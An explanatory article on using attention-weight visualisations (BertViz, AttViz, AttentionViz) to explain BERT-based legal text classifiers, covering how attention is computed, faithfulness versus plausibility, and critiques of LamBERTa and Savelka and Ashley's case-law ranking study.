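# Attention-weight visualisation as an explanation method for BERT-based legal text classifiers, and its limits

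## How a BERT model classifies a legal text, and what an attention weight is

Attention-weight visualisation is a way of explaining a text classifier's predictions. A researcher takes certain numbers that the model computes while making a prediction, displays them over the words of the input, and presents the result as an explanation. In legal research the classifier is often a version of BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and the input is a question about the law, a sentence from a judgment or the record of a whole case.

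*Unsupervised Law Article Mining based on Deep Pre-Trained Language Representation Models* (Tagarelli and Simeri, 2021) presents LamBERTa, a group of models that take a passage in ordinary Italian and predict which article of the Italian Civil Code fits it best. For a sentence about a succession opening at the moment of death, in the place where the deceased last lived, the right answer is Article 456. A lawyer who receives this answer will want to know why the model chose Article 456 and not Article 457, which concerns inheritance by law or by will. The output is only a list of probabilities, one per article, so it doesn't explain the choice.

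Researchers have also trained these models for other legal tasks. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained one to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) had found a violation in a case. Savelka and Ashley (2021), in *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained one to rate sentences from American case law by how well they explain a term in a statute. For the term "common business purpose", a sentence stating that common ownership of two businesses does not establish such a purpose is useful to a lawyer, while one that merely lists the phrase as the third part of a test is close to useless. Law students sorted 26,959 sentences on 42 terms into four grades of value, and the model learned to predict the grade.

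### From the text to the prediction

Before BERT processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. *Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022) gives the example of "rescinded", which the standard BERT vocabulary splits into three pieces and a vocabulary drawn from legal text splits into two, "rescind" and the ending "ed". Tagarelli and Simeri added 698 terms to the vocabulary of their model for the book on successions so that the tokeniser would keep important legal words whole. Attention weights belong to tokens, so anyone who wants a single weight for "rescinded" has to decide how to combine the weights of its pieces.

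The tokeniser also puts a special token, [CLS], at the front of every text and a separator at the end. Each token then enters the model as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. This is ample for a single sentence, which averages about 64 tokens in the statutory-term data, but far too few for most judgments. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, found that 79.6% of the ECtHR cases in their training data exceeded the limit. They kept the first 256 and the last 256 tokens of each long case and discarded the middle. The discarded tokens could not affect the prediction and have no attention weights, so a visualisation of the weights covers only the tokens they kept. Other researchers split the judgment into chunks and use another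 model to combine them.

The vectors, at most 512 of them, pass through 12 layers. Each layer updates every vector in two steps. First, 12 attention heads working in parallel mix information from other tokens into each token's vector. Then a small network transforms each vector separately. After the twelfth layer, each token has a final vector that reflects the token and much of the text around it.

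In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pass only one of these vectors to the classifier, the final [CLS] vector, which stands for the whole text. The classification layer multiplies it by a matrix with one row of 768 numbers for each possible label, which gives one score per label. LamBERTa's model for the book on successions has 345 labels, one for each article in the book. Where exactly one label applies, a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Where several may apply, as in El Kacemi and colleagues' task with ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, a sigmoid function gives each label its own probability between 0 and 1. Savelka and Ashley turned the probabilities of their four grades into a ranking score by multiplying them by 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively and adding up the results.

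A word such as "death" can affect the prediction only through what the attention heads carry into the [CLS] vector, either directly or through other tokens. In the last layer, the only weights that can affect the prediction are those in the row that updates [CLS]. A visualisation may therefore show a thick line between "succession" and "death" in that layer even though the weight it represents does not affect the prediction.

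The [CLS] vector acquires its role through training. In pre-training, BERT learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden tokens and whether one passage follows another. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the model's parameters on labelled examples for the task. Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence. Attention weights from a model that was never trained on the legal labels therefore give a lawyer no information about how a fine-tuned classifier assigns them.

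### LEGAL-BERT and its place in 2026

Standard BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia. For *LEGAL-BERT*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020) collected 12 GB of English legal text. US contracts make up 34% of it and US court cases 28%. The rest is EU and UK legislation, judgments of the European Court of Justice and cases from the ECtHR (about 4%). Some versions of LEGAL-BERT are standard BERT trained further on this text. Another is trained from scratch, with a new vocabulary that fits legal language. The test-set gains over a carefully tuned standard BERT were modest, at 0.8% for predicting whether the ECtHR found any violation and 2.5% for the harder task of predicting which articles were violated. The main version has the same 12 layers of 12 heads as BERT-base, so the same tools can display the attention of both.

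BERT models are no longer the strongest available for legal text. In *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning*, Wang and Savelka (2026) revisited the task of rating case-law sentences, using ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Its best variant scored 0.66 on a measure of how well the top ten sentences were ranked, where 1 is a perfect order. This was about level with older BERT models. GPT-5.4, given only written instructions and no training on the task, scored 0.82.

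BERT models nevertheless remain in research use. Namazov and colleagues tried ModernBERT and a law-trained model for long documents, but chose LEGAL-BERT because it classified ECtHR cases better than either. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77. El Kacemi and colleagues also based their study on LEGAL-BERT. Such models are small, and anyone can download them and read every number they compute, which is not possible with a commercial model behind an interface.

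### What an attention weight is

An attention weight is computed inside one head of one layer. The head multiplies each token's current vector by three matrices learned in training, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. In BERT-base, each of these has 64 numbers. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token in the text, including its own. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the update.

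Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the network design behind BERT, write the whole operation in one line:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, which is 8 in BERT-base, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then converts each row of scores into weights by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

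As an example of the arithmetic for one row, suppose a text has three tokens and the head is updating "opens". The scores below are invented and have already been divided by √d.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| succession | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| opens | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| [CLS] | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The weights sum to one. In this head, 66% of the mixture that updates "opens" comes from "succession", 24% from "opens" itself and 10% from [CLS].

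Each weight depends on the scores of all the tokens in the text. If the text had a fourth token with a score of 2.0, the weight of "succession" would drop from 0.66 to 0.40, although its own match with "opens" had not changed. Equal weights in two texts of different length can therefore come from different scores. Without the division by 8, the three original scores would be 16, 8 and 0.8, and the weight of "succession" would be more than 0.999. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this scaling because they suspected that such extreme values would hinder training.

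For a text of 512 tokens, each head produces a 512 by 512 table of weights, so the 144 heads together produce about 37.7 million weights for one prediction. Even a 64-token sentence produces about 590,000. Nobody can look at all of them, so anyone making an attention display has to choose certain heads and layers or average over them.

### Why the weights look like reasons

Attention weights appeal to researchers who have to answer a lawyer's question, "why this article?". The model has already computed them, so no further experiment is needed. Each row sums to one, which makes it tempting to read the weights as percentages. Each weight also belongs to a piece of text that the lawyer can recognise, whereas the 768 numbers of the [CLS] vector are meaningless to a human reader.

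This idea dates from the paper that introduced the architecture, in which Vaswani and colleagues remark that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and report that many heads appear to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences. In the legal literature, Tagarelli and Simeri go further and describe attention as a way for a model to weight parts of the text by how informative they are or how important they are to a task. On that basis, they examined LamBERTa with BertViz, an interactive tool that draws the weights as lines between words. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023), a survey of such models in law, describes attention in much the same terms.

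The attention formula contains queries, keys and values, but no label. Fine-tuning on legal labels changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so a head may well come to give high weights to legally relevant words. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so whether it happens in a given model has to be tested by experiment.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse two standards for judging an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction.

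Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. Suppose the display highlights two previous convictions for burglary, but the prediction depended on the defendant's home address. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case, and they seem to be right, because the judge has no reason to question this explanation as they would an odd-looking one.

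An explanation can also score well on faithfulness without being legally convincing. Namazov and colleagues used a method that searches for the passages on which a classifier's prediction depends. Two standard tests of faithfulness check whether the passages alone preserve the prediction and whether removing them weakens it. The method scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these tests, against 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen text. A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases and found that in seven of them the passages neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. Ten cases is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the problem occurs.

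A lawyer's approval therefore cannot test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because they would trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

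Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map, which colours text by importance, as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others. They hold that this claim needs testing whatever its source, and expressly include attention, which some earlier researchers had regarded as inherently interpretable. Heat-maps also assume that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another. This assumption fits legal language poorly, since the effect of "violation" depends heavily on whether "no" precedes it. Because any explanation simplifies, counter-examples to strict faithfulness can always be found, so Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

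### Other ways to score words

Researchers usually compare attention with other feature attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its importance to a prediction. Three kinds recur in the legal studies.

Gradient-based attribution measures how strongly the score for a label responds to a tiny change in a token's input vector, and often multiplies this slope by the vector itself. The slope can be zero where the output has levelled off, even for a token that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore introduces integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

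In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which removes words from a text at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the classifier for texts close to the original. Using LIME, they found that a classifier with 94% accuracy at telling texts on Christianity from texts on atheism relied on words like "Posting" and "Host".

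*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between the model's output for a given text and its average output among the input features. Each feature's share is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. In practice, the software has to estimate this average.

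These methods can also be unfaithful and need the same tests, but they start from the model's output and score words for a particular label. A negative score marks a word as evidence against that label. An attention weight is never negative and is not specific to any label. A classifier for ten Convention articles produces ten probabilities in one run but only one set of attention weights, so the visualisation is the same for Article 6 as for Article 8.

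## How interactive tools display attention

BertViz is an open-source program that Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center introduced in 2019, building on a tool Llion Jones had written two years earlier. Tagarelli and Simeri used it to examine LamBERTa, and researchers have also applied it to a classifier for US law.

Jones's tool could overlay the heads of a single layer. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) points out that every head in every layer produces its own pattern, so the larger version of BERT, with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 patterns for each input. He therefore added one view that shows all the heads at once and another that shows how a single weight is computed.

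### From a classifier to a picture

BertViz runs in a notebook, a browser document that combines Python code with its results. The sample code in PyPI's *BertViz*, the documentation page for the current release, is about ten lines long. It loads a model through Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used code library, and sets an option to return the attention weights. The model can be a standard one or the analyst's own fine-tuned classifier. The tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, and the model processes them. Along with its usual output, the library returns one block of weights per layer, each containing one table per head. The code passes these blocks and the list of tokens to BertViz, which draws the visualisation. The analyst chooses a layer and one or more heads from a menu.

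The sample code loads a general-purpose model, so an analyst who copies it without changing the model's name will see the attention of a model that was never trained on the legal labels. It also loads the model without a classification layer, so BertViz can draw a complete picture for a text that the model has not classified. Adding that layer would not change the attention weights, because it comes after all the attention heads. But an analyst should still load the full classifier and record the predicted label and its probability from the same run, so that the reader can tell which prediction the picture is supposed to explain.

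### The head view and the sentence filter

The head view shows the text twice, as two columns of tokens. Lines run from each token on the left, which the head is updating, to the tokens on the right whose values go into the update. Researchers say the left-hand token "attends to" the right-hand ones. A thicker line means a larger weight, and each head has its own colour. Information moves from right to left, so a thick line from "opens" on the left to "succession" on the right means "succession" contributes a lot to the new vector for "opens".

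Selecting a token on the left hides the lines from all other tokens. For a classifier, the most useful selection is [CLS] in the last layer, since only the weights that update [CLS] can still affect the prediction. BertViz numbers layers and heads from zero, so the last layer of BERT-base is layer 11.

BERT also accepts two passages as one input, for example a statutory provision and a sentence from a judgment. For such pairs, BertViz has a filter that shows only the lines from one passage to the other, or only those within one passage. The analyst must supply the position where the second passage starts. Vig demonstrates the filter with "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". In one head the strong lines stay within each sentence, and in another they cross between the two. The filter only changes the display, so the model has still mixed in information along the hidden lines,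 including any that run to the separator between the passages.

### The model view

The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with one row for each layer and one column for each head. The thumbnails are too small to read the words, but they show the general shape of each pattern. For example, a head in which each token attends to the one before it looks very different from a head that spreads its weight evenly. Clicking on a thumbnail enlarges it.

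The grid is practical for a sentence of ten words. For a 512-token input, Devlin and colleagues' BERT-base produces about 37.7 million attention weights, which take up about 151 megabytes at four bytes each. A single head has 262,144 of them, each of which could be a line on the screen. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of weights.

According to its PyPI page, BertViz is designed for shorter inputs, and long ones can slow it down or disconnect Colab, Google's online notebook service. The page suggests displaying only some of the layers, so an analyst working with a long legal text may have to exclude layers before seeing what is in them.

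### The neuron view

The neuron view shows how one token's attention weights arise from its query and the other tokens' keys. It draws the 64 numbers of each query and key vector as a row of coloured cells, blue for positive and orange for negative. The head multiplies each number in the query by the number in the same position in the key. The view shows the 64 products, their sum, and the weight that softmax produces from the scaled sums.

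Suppose the vectors had only three numbers. A query of (2, −1, 0.5) and a key of (3, 1, 2) would give the products 6, −1 and 1, which sum to 6. The first cell would be dark blue, showing that most of the score came from the first position. The reader still wouldn't know what that position stands for, because the numbers in these vectors have no labels.

This view works only with the special versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with BertViz, because the ordinary library does not return queries and keys. It therefore does not support newer architectures such as ModernBERT. None of the three views shows the value vectors, although the attention weights multiply them. Vig listed them as a future addition.

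### What Vig found with the three views

Vig's examples come from general language, and two of the three concern GPT-2, a model that generates text. In the first, he gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The model continued the text as if "She" were the nurse and "He" the doctor. The head view showed a head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggests that this head is a possible source of gender bias. The attention pattern is consistent with the generated text, but he did not change the head's weights to see whether the text would change too, so the example does not establish that this head caused the bias.

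The second example uses BERT and the model view. A researcher studying how a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing would look for heads that connect words across the sentences. These heads are easy to find in the grid because their lines form a cross-hatched shape, as in layer 3, head 0. Vig used a standard BERT model that had not been fine-tuned to compare meanings, so the example shows how to find candidate heads quickly but not whether a fine-tuned model would depend on them.

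Vig's third example is the most relevant to readers of legal text. In one GPT-2 head, the weights decreased with distance from the token being updated. The neuron view showed that nearly all the tokens had very similar queries, so the pattern hardly depended on the text's content. A few of the 64 vector positions seemed to produce this pattern. If a legal classifier has a head like this, a thick line between "unlawful" and "detention" may mean only that the two words are next to each other. An analyst can check by displaying the same head on an unrelated text of similar length.

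*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), an earlier paper on the tool, reports another pattern that has little to do with meaning. Many GPT-2 heads put all their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Vig thinks this is a kind of idle state when the text does not contain the feature that the head responds to. A reader unaware of this could easily mistake the first word for the most important one.

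In the earlier paper, Vig writes that attention can help to interpret a model's decisions, and leaves the effect of attention on predictions to future work. In the later one, he writes that attention can help to interpret a model, but adds that its value for explaining individual predictions may be limited. The current documentation on PyPI states more directly that visualising attention "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions", and refers users who want to know how the input affected the output to feature attribution tools. A legal study that presents a BertViz picture as the reason for a prediction therefore uses the tool in a way its documentation advises against.

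### From lines to coloured text

Lines between words are hard to read in anything longer than a sentence, so many researchers use a heat-map instead. A heat-map shows only one score per word, so the analyst has to reduce BERT-base's 144 tables of weights to a single row.

A common procedure averages the last layer's 12 heads into one table. The analyst then takes the row that updates [CLS], which has one weight for each token. Alternatively, the analyst can average each column to measure how much weight each token receives across the text. The two methods can give different results. For a 512-token text, the last layer's [CLS] rows contain 6,144 weights across the 12 heads, or about 0.016% of all the attention weights the model computes for that text.

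The next steps remove the special tokens and join the pieces of split words. In an invented example, the tokeniser splits "buyer rescinded contract" into "buyer", "rescind", "ed" and "contract". The averaged [CLS] row gives 0.12 to [CLS] and 0.64 to the separator, which often receives a large share of attention from BERT heads. Only 0.24 remains for the words, and dividing their weights by 0.24 makes them sum to one again.

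| Word | Original weight | Score if the pieces are added | Score if the pieces are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| buyer | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| rescinded | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| contract | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

"Rescinded" is the most important word in the text if the analyst adds the attention weights of its pieces, and the least important if the analyst averages them, even though the model and its prediction are the same. Adding favours words that the tokeniser splits, which in a model with a general vocabulary will often be the rarer legal terms. A heat-map made this way may therefore seem to reflect legal knowledge partly because of how the tokeniser splits words.

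Removing the special tokens also hides that 76% of the weight went to tokens with no legal content. It makes sense to remove them, because the separator would otherwise dominate every picture, but the caption should give the share of weight removed.

### Heads, layers and colours

Averaging over heads can reverse a ranking as well. Suppose one head gives "burglary" a weight of 0.90 and the other eleven give it 0.01 each. Its average is 0.084, so a comma that receives 0.09 from every head would rank above it. An analyst who shows only the head with the 0.90 weight would present "burglary" as decisive. The weights would be accurate in both displays. PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, a ready-made attention component for people who build their own models, returns weights averaged over the heads by default. Hugging Face's version of BERT keeps the heads separate.

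The choice of layer changes what a word in the visualisation represents. Because every layer mixes in information from other tokens, a large weight on "death" in the last layer may reflect information from another word. Some researchers combine the layers mathematically instead of choosing one.

Colour is the last step, and probably the one that readers are least likely to question. Many heat-maps give the highest-scoring word in each text the darkest shade and scale the other shades to match. A top word with a weight of 0.08 then looks the same as a top word with a weight of 0.80 in another text. A fixed scale from 0 to 1 avoids this but can hide differences between words in long texts. If a head spread its weight evenly over 512 tokens, each would receive about 0.002. A token with a weight of 0.01 has five times that share but would look almost white.

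An analyst who tries several layers, heads and scalings and publishes the most convincing picture can make almost any classifier look sensible. Choosing these settings before looking at the examples would reduce this risk, as would showing the same head for cases the model got wrong.

### AttViz, exBERT and AttentionViz

Other tools address gaps in BertViz. AttViz, by Škrlj and colleagues (2020), is a website that colours the tokens of a text by their attention weights and can combine the heads into a single score. It is the closest of these tools to the heat-map procedure above. exBERT, by Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020), adds a search function. The user selects a token, and exBERT finds tokens with similar vectors in a large collection of annotated text, which helps the user guess what kind of information the vector holds.

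Both tools, like BertViz, start from one text at a time. A pattern in one sentence may be a coincidence, and checking a hundred sentences by hand is tedious. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore plots the queries and keys of many sentences together. For each head, it shows about 10,000 queries and keys from 200 sentences as points in two or three dimensions. A query and a key that lie close together should have a high score.

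Queries and keys often form two separate clouds, which would make the distances between them meaningless. Yeh and colleagues solve this by adding the same vector to every key. This shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount, which does not affect the softmax weights. For example, the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 produce the same weights as 5.0, 4.0 and 3.1. Yeh and colleagues also multiply all the queries by a constant and divide all the keys by it, which leaves every score unchanged. After these adjustments, the correlation between distance and score in BERT averaged −0.938, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always had higher scores.

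The plots make some heads easy to recognise. Several in BERT's layer 3 form spirals, and in the one that Yeh and colleagues examined closely, each token mostly attended to the next one. The shapes stayed much the same across language tasks, except in some later layers when the input was sentence pairs from a test of logical inference. In those layers, the start, middle and end of the text received most of the weight. These patterns support Vig's observation that many heads depend more on position than content. However, Yeh and colleagues studied a standard BERT, and a fine-tuned legal model might behave differently, especially in its later layers.

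AttentionViz can also display single sentences, in a style borrowed from BertViz. Users can hide the special tokens, and the tool then rescales the remaining weights. It draws lines on the plots for only the two largest weights of each token, to keep the plots readable. A token that spreads its weight evenly over thirty others therefore gets two lines, as does a token that concentrates its weight on two.

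Yeh and colleagues showed the tool to four researchers. Several valued the overview of all the heads, but one doubted the plots. Reducing 64 numbers to two or three distorts distances, and that researcher asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The tool is also impractical for legal researchers because preparing one set of 200 sentences took about three hours on a powerful graphics processor, and users could not add their own texts on the spot.

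### Software that does not return the weights

All these tools need the complete tables of weights, which current software often avoids producing. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to version 5.12 of the Transformers library, the basic method of computing attention stores the full table in memory, which makes it slow for long texts. Faster methods rearrange the calculation. FlashAttention-2, for example, works through the table in small blocks. The choice of method does not change the model's predictions, but a fast method may leave no table to display.

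By default, the library uses a fast attention method built into PyTorch. In documentation from 2025, Hugging Face states that this method cannot return attention weights, and that requesting them triggers a warning and a switch to the slower basic method. In an earlier version, the switch failed for some users, who received an empty entry for each of the 12 layers and had to select the basic method themselves by setting `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading the model. BertViz's sample code does not include this setting, so adding it is a sensible precaution, as is checking that each row of weights sums to one before drawing anything.

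PyTorch's own attention component involves the same trade-off. It returns weights by default, but its documentation advises turning them off for the best performance. A court or company that runs a classifier at full speed will therefore probably not have the attention weights for past decisions. To display them, it would have to rerun the same version of the model on the same text.

### Maintenance and newer tools

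BertViz still works with most models in the Transformers library, but its development has slowed. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded in April 2025 that the code had last changed in August 2023. The PyPI upload details for the latest release, 1.4.1, list Python 3.11.11, which came out in December 2024, so the release must date from then or later.

Most newer attention displays are for other kinds of model. *Transformers Attention Viz*, which a developer announced on Hugging Face's forum in 2025, shows how models such as CLIP and BLIP connect words with parts of an image. *GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* (2025) displays the weights of GPT-2's 12 layers in a web browser. Neither is designed for text classifiers, and BertViz is still the more practical choice for a BERT model trained on legal labels.

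## What two legal studies concluded from BertViz pictures

In 2021, Tagarelli and Simeri published BertViz pictures of the legal classifier LamBERTa, and Savelka and Ashley published pictures of their own classifier, which rates case-law sentences. Both pairs found that the attention weights connected words that a lawyer would also connect. Savelka and Ashley's pictures come closer to explaining a prediction because they show which words contribute to the vector used for classification, while Tagarelli and Simeri's show which words contribute to another word's vector.

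### How LamBERTa learned the Civil Code

Tagarelli and Simeri had no collection of legal questions with known answers, so they trained LamBERTa on the Civil Code. They took an Italian BERT model, pre-trained on 81 GB of general text, and fine-tuned it to recognise which article a passage came from. They made at least 32 training examples from each article's title and sentences. Articles in the book on successions have only four or five sentences on average, counting the title, so the same sentences recurred many times across those examples.

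Tagarelli and Simeri used the whole code for training, so they put together several sets of queries for testing, some close to the code's wording and others far from it. The table gives results for the model trained on the book on successions. Recall is the share of an article's queries for which the model ranked that article first, averaged over all articles.

| Queries | Recall | Share with the right article in the top ten |
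|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the code | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| The same sentences, translated into English and back | 0.828 | 0.941 |
| Legal experts' comments on the articles | 0.313 | 0.655 |
| Decisions of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court | 0.292 | 0.726 |

A recall of 0.292 is far above chance with 345 articles to choose from, and LamBERTa beat the five older types of neural classifier that Tagarelli and Simeri tried. But its first choice was usually wrong on court decisions, which are much closer to what lawyers work with than the code's own sentences are.

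### The lines from "successione" and "eredità"

For their section on explainability, Tagarelli and Simeri used BertViz's head view on passages from the book on successions. They published pictures for "successione" (succession) and described their findings for "eredità" (inheritance) in the text.

| Article | Subject of the passage | Selected word | Linked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 | When and where a succession opens | successione | apre (opens), morte (death), defunto (deceased) |
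| 737 | What children and spouses must give to their co-heirs | successione | coniuge (spouse), donazione (donation), coeredi (co-heirs), conferire (give), concorrono (contribute), defunto |
| 457 | Inheritance by law or by will | eredità | testamento (will), legittima (legitimate), testamentaria (testamentary) |
| 683 | Revoking a will by a later will that fails | eredità | testamento, testatore (testator), premorto (already dead), indegno (unworthy), rinunziato (renounced) |

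The picture for Article 456 combines two attention heads. For Article 737, a picture of one head links "successione" to the spouse and the donation, and a picture of two heads also shows links to the co-heirs and the two verbs.

Tagarelli and Simeri conclude that the links are meaningful and more complex than those of the many BERT heads that simply connect each word to the next one or to the separator. They also conclude that the patterns "consistently hold across various sentences sharing words", even when the sentences come from different articles and differ greatly in length. They add that the patterns persisted in other inputs, but they don't report how many they checked or how often a pattern failed to appear.

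The links look meaningful, but nearly every noun and verb in a passage from the law of succession has something to do with succession. If the heads had linked "successione" in Article 456 to "luogo" (place) and "domicilio" (domicile) instead of "morte" and "defunto", the picture would have looked just as sensible. It is hard to think of a result, other than lines to prepositions and commas, that would have counted against the model.

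The four examples are weaker evidence for persistence than they seem. "Successione" is linked to "defunto" in both Article 456 and Article 737, and "eredità" is linked to "testamento" in both Article 457 and Article 683. In each pair, the linked noun is the only other noun that the two passages share, so no other link between nouns could have recurred. It is encouraging that both links did recur, but two cases are a very small sample. Tagarelli and Simeri could have chosen the heads using one article and then counted how often the same links appeared in the rest of the book's 1,561 sentences.

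Even a completely stable link would explain little about a prediction, because the model chooses among 345 articles in the same area of law. If "successione" draws on "defunto" in both Article 456 and Article 737, that link alone cannot explain why the model chose one article over the other. A lawyer who asks why the model chose an article needs to know what distinguished the passage from similar ones.

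The lines also don't help with that question, because they show what goes into the vector for "successione", not what passes from it to [CLS]. If they come from the last layer, the weights they represent have no effect on the prediction. Neither the text nor the caption specifies the layer.

Tagarelli and Simeri write that they are investigating how the model forms complex relationships between tokens, and *LamBERTa* (2022), a short summary of the work, describes their aim in the same way. They do not present the lines as the reason for any particular prediction. The pictures are reasonable evidence that some heads relate some legal words to each other. However, a reader could wrongly take a section headed "explainability" to be about why the model chose an article.

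### Savelka and Ashley's ranking model

Savelka and Ashley fine-tuned three versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to grade their case-law sentences. One version received only the sentence, another the term and the sentence, and the third the whole statutory provision and the sentence. They scored the order of the top ten results for each term, with 1 being a perfect order.

| Method | Average score for the top ten |
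|---|---|
| Random order | 0.43 |
| Standard keyword search | 0.54 |
| Best earlier system | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, sentence only | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, term and sentence | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa, provision and sentence | 0.71 |

The scores varied a lot from term to term, with standard deviations of around 0.2 for the three RoBERTa versions, so the small gap between the last two rows is weak evidence of a real difference.

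Savelka and Ashley then read the rankings to find out what the models had learned. The version with the term tended to rank sentences high if they put the term in quotation marks, and it seemed to recognise certain grammatical patterns around the term. One sentence states that airplanes cannot fly without wings, yet not every wing design has "independent economic value". The sentence-only version had failed to identify it as valuable, while the version with the term correctly ranked it very high.

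They used BertViz only after forming these ideas, to check whether the attention weights were consistent with them. This is sounder than looking through pictures for something interesting, because they already had some idea from the rankings of what to look for.

### The lines from the first token

The three pictures come from the version that receives the term and the sentence. They show the attention weights that update the first special token, RoBERTa's equivalent of [CLS]. Savelka and Ashley chose this token because its vector goes to the classifier.

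In all three pictures, the first token attends to the term and to the place where the sentence mentions it. It also attends to other parts of each sentence: in one, the words "to satisfy the common business purpose requirement"; in another, the quotation marks around "digital musical recording"; and in the third, parts of the phrase "that all ... have independent economic value", which matches the sentence about airplane wings. Savelka and Ashley think these parts suggest that a sentence is valuable. They also cite Vig's warning that "one needs to be very conservative" in drawing conclusions, and claim only that the pictures give some indication of what influences the vector used for classification.

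That is a careful claim, and the choice of token supports it, because these weights update the vector the prediction depends on, or an earlier version of that vector.

Savelka and Ashley write that all three examples show the model establishing a relationship between the term and its mention in the sentence, which is more than their pictures support. The pictures show a line from the first token to the term and another from the first token to the mention. A relationship between the term and the mention would more naturally appear as a line from one to the other, which these pictures leave out. The model may well compare them, but it could also detect each one separately.

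The scores are better evidence on this point. Adding the term to the input raised the average from 0.59 to 0.69 and improved the results for sentences like the one about airplane wings. This suggests, independently of the attention weights, that the model uses the term when it judges the sentence.

The weights on the highlighted words also need to be compared with those in worthless sentences. Every sentence in the collection mentions its term, because Savelka and Ashley searched for sentences that did. A strong weight on the mention therefore distinguishes good sentences from bad ones only if it is larger in the good ones. Quotation marks also appear around the term in the nearly useless sentence that lists "common business purpose" as the third part of a test. If the weight from the first token to the quotation marks is just as large there, they do not explain a high grade.

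### Selected heads and successful examples

Neither paper explains how the heads in its pictures were chosen. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads offers 144 pictures of single heads for each selected word. BertViz's head view shows one layer at a time, so heads can be paired only within a layer, which adds 66 pairs per layer, or 792 in total. If only one in a hundred of these 936 pictures happened to look legally meaningful, an analyst who went through them all would still find about nine for every word.

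Tagarelli and Simeri acknowledge that their examples are a selection, but a reader cannot tell whether the selection is typical. They also do not state whether the heads for Article 737 are the same as those for Article 456. If the heads differ, the pictures show only that some head can produce a sensible link in each passage, which is a much weaker result than one head producing sensible links in both.

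Neither paper compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. An Italian BERT trained on Wikipedia and web pages has processed "successione", "morte" and "defunto" together many times, so it might produce the same lines without being trained to predict articles. In GPT-2, a general model, Vig found heads that connect the items of a list or relate to acronyms, and he saw similar patterns in the same heads for other inputs. The persistence of a pattern across inputs is therefore not evidence that it comes from legal training. Even if the lines predate fine-tuning, the classifier could still depend on them, so comparing the two models would show only where the lines came from.

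Another weakness is that all four of Tagarelli and Simeri's passages come from the code, where the model is almost always right because it trained on that text. They published no picture for a court decision, the kind of query where a user would most need help judging the answer. A picture of a wrong prediction would have been especially useful, because if the lines look just as sensible when LamBERTa chooses the wrong article, a lawyer cannot use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

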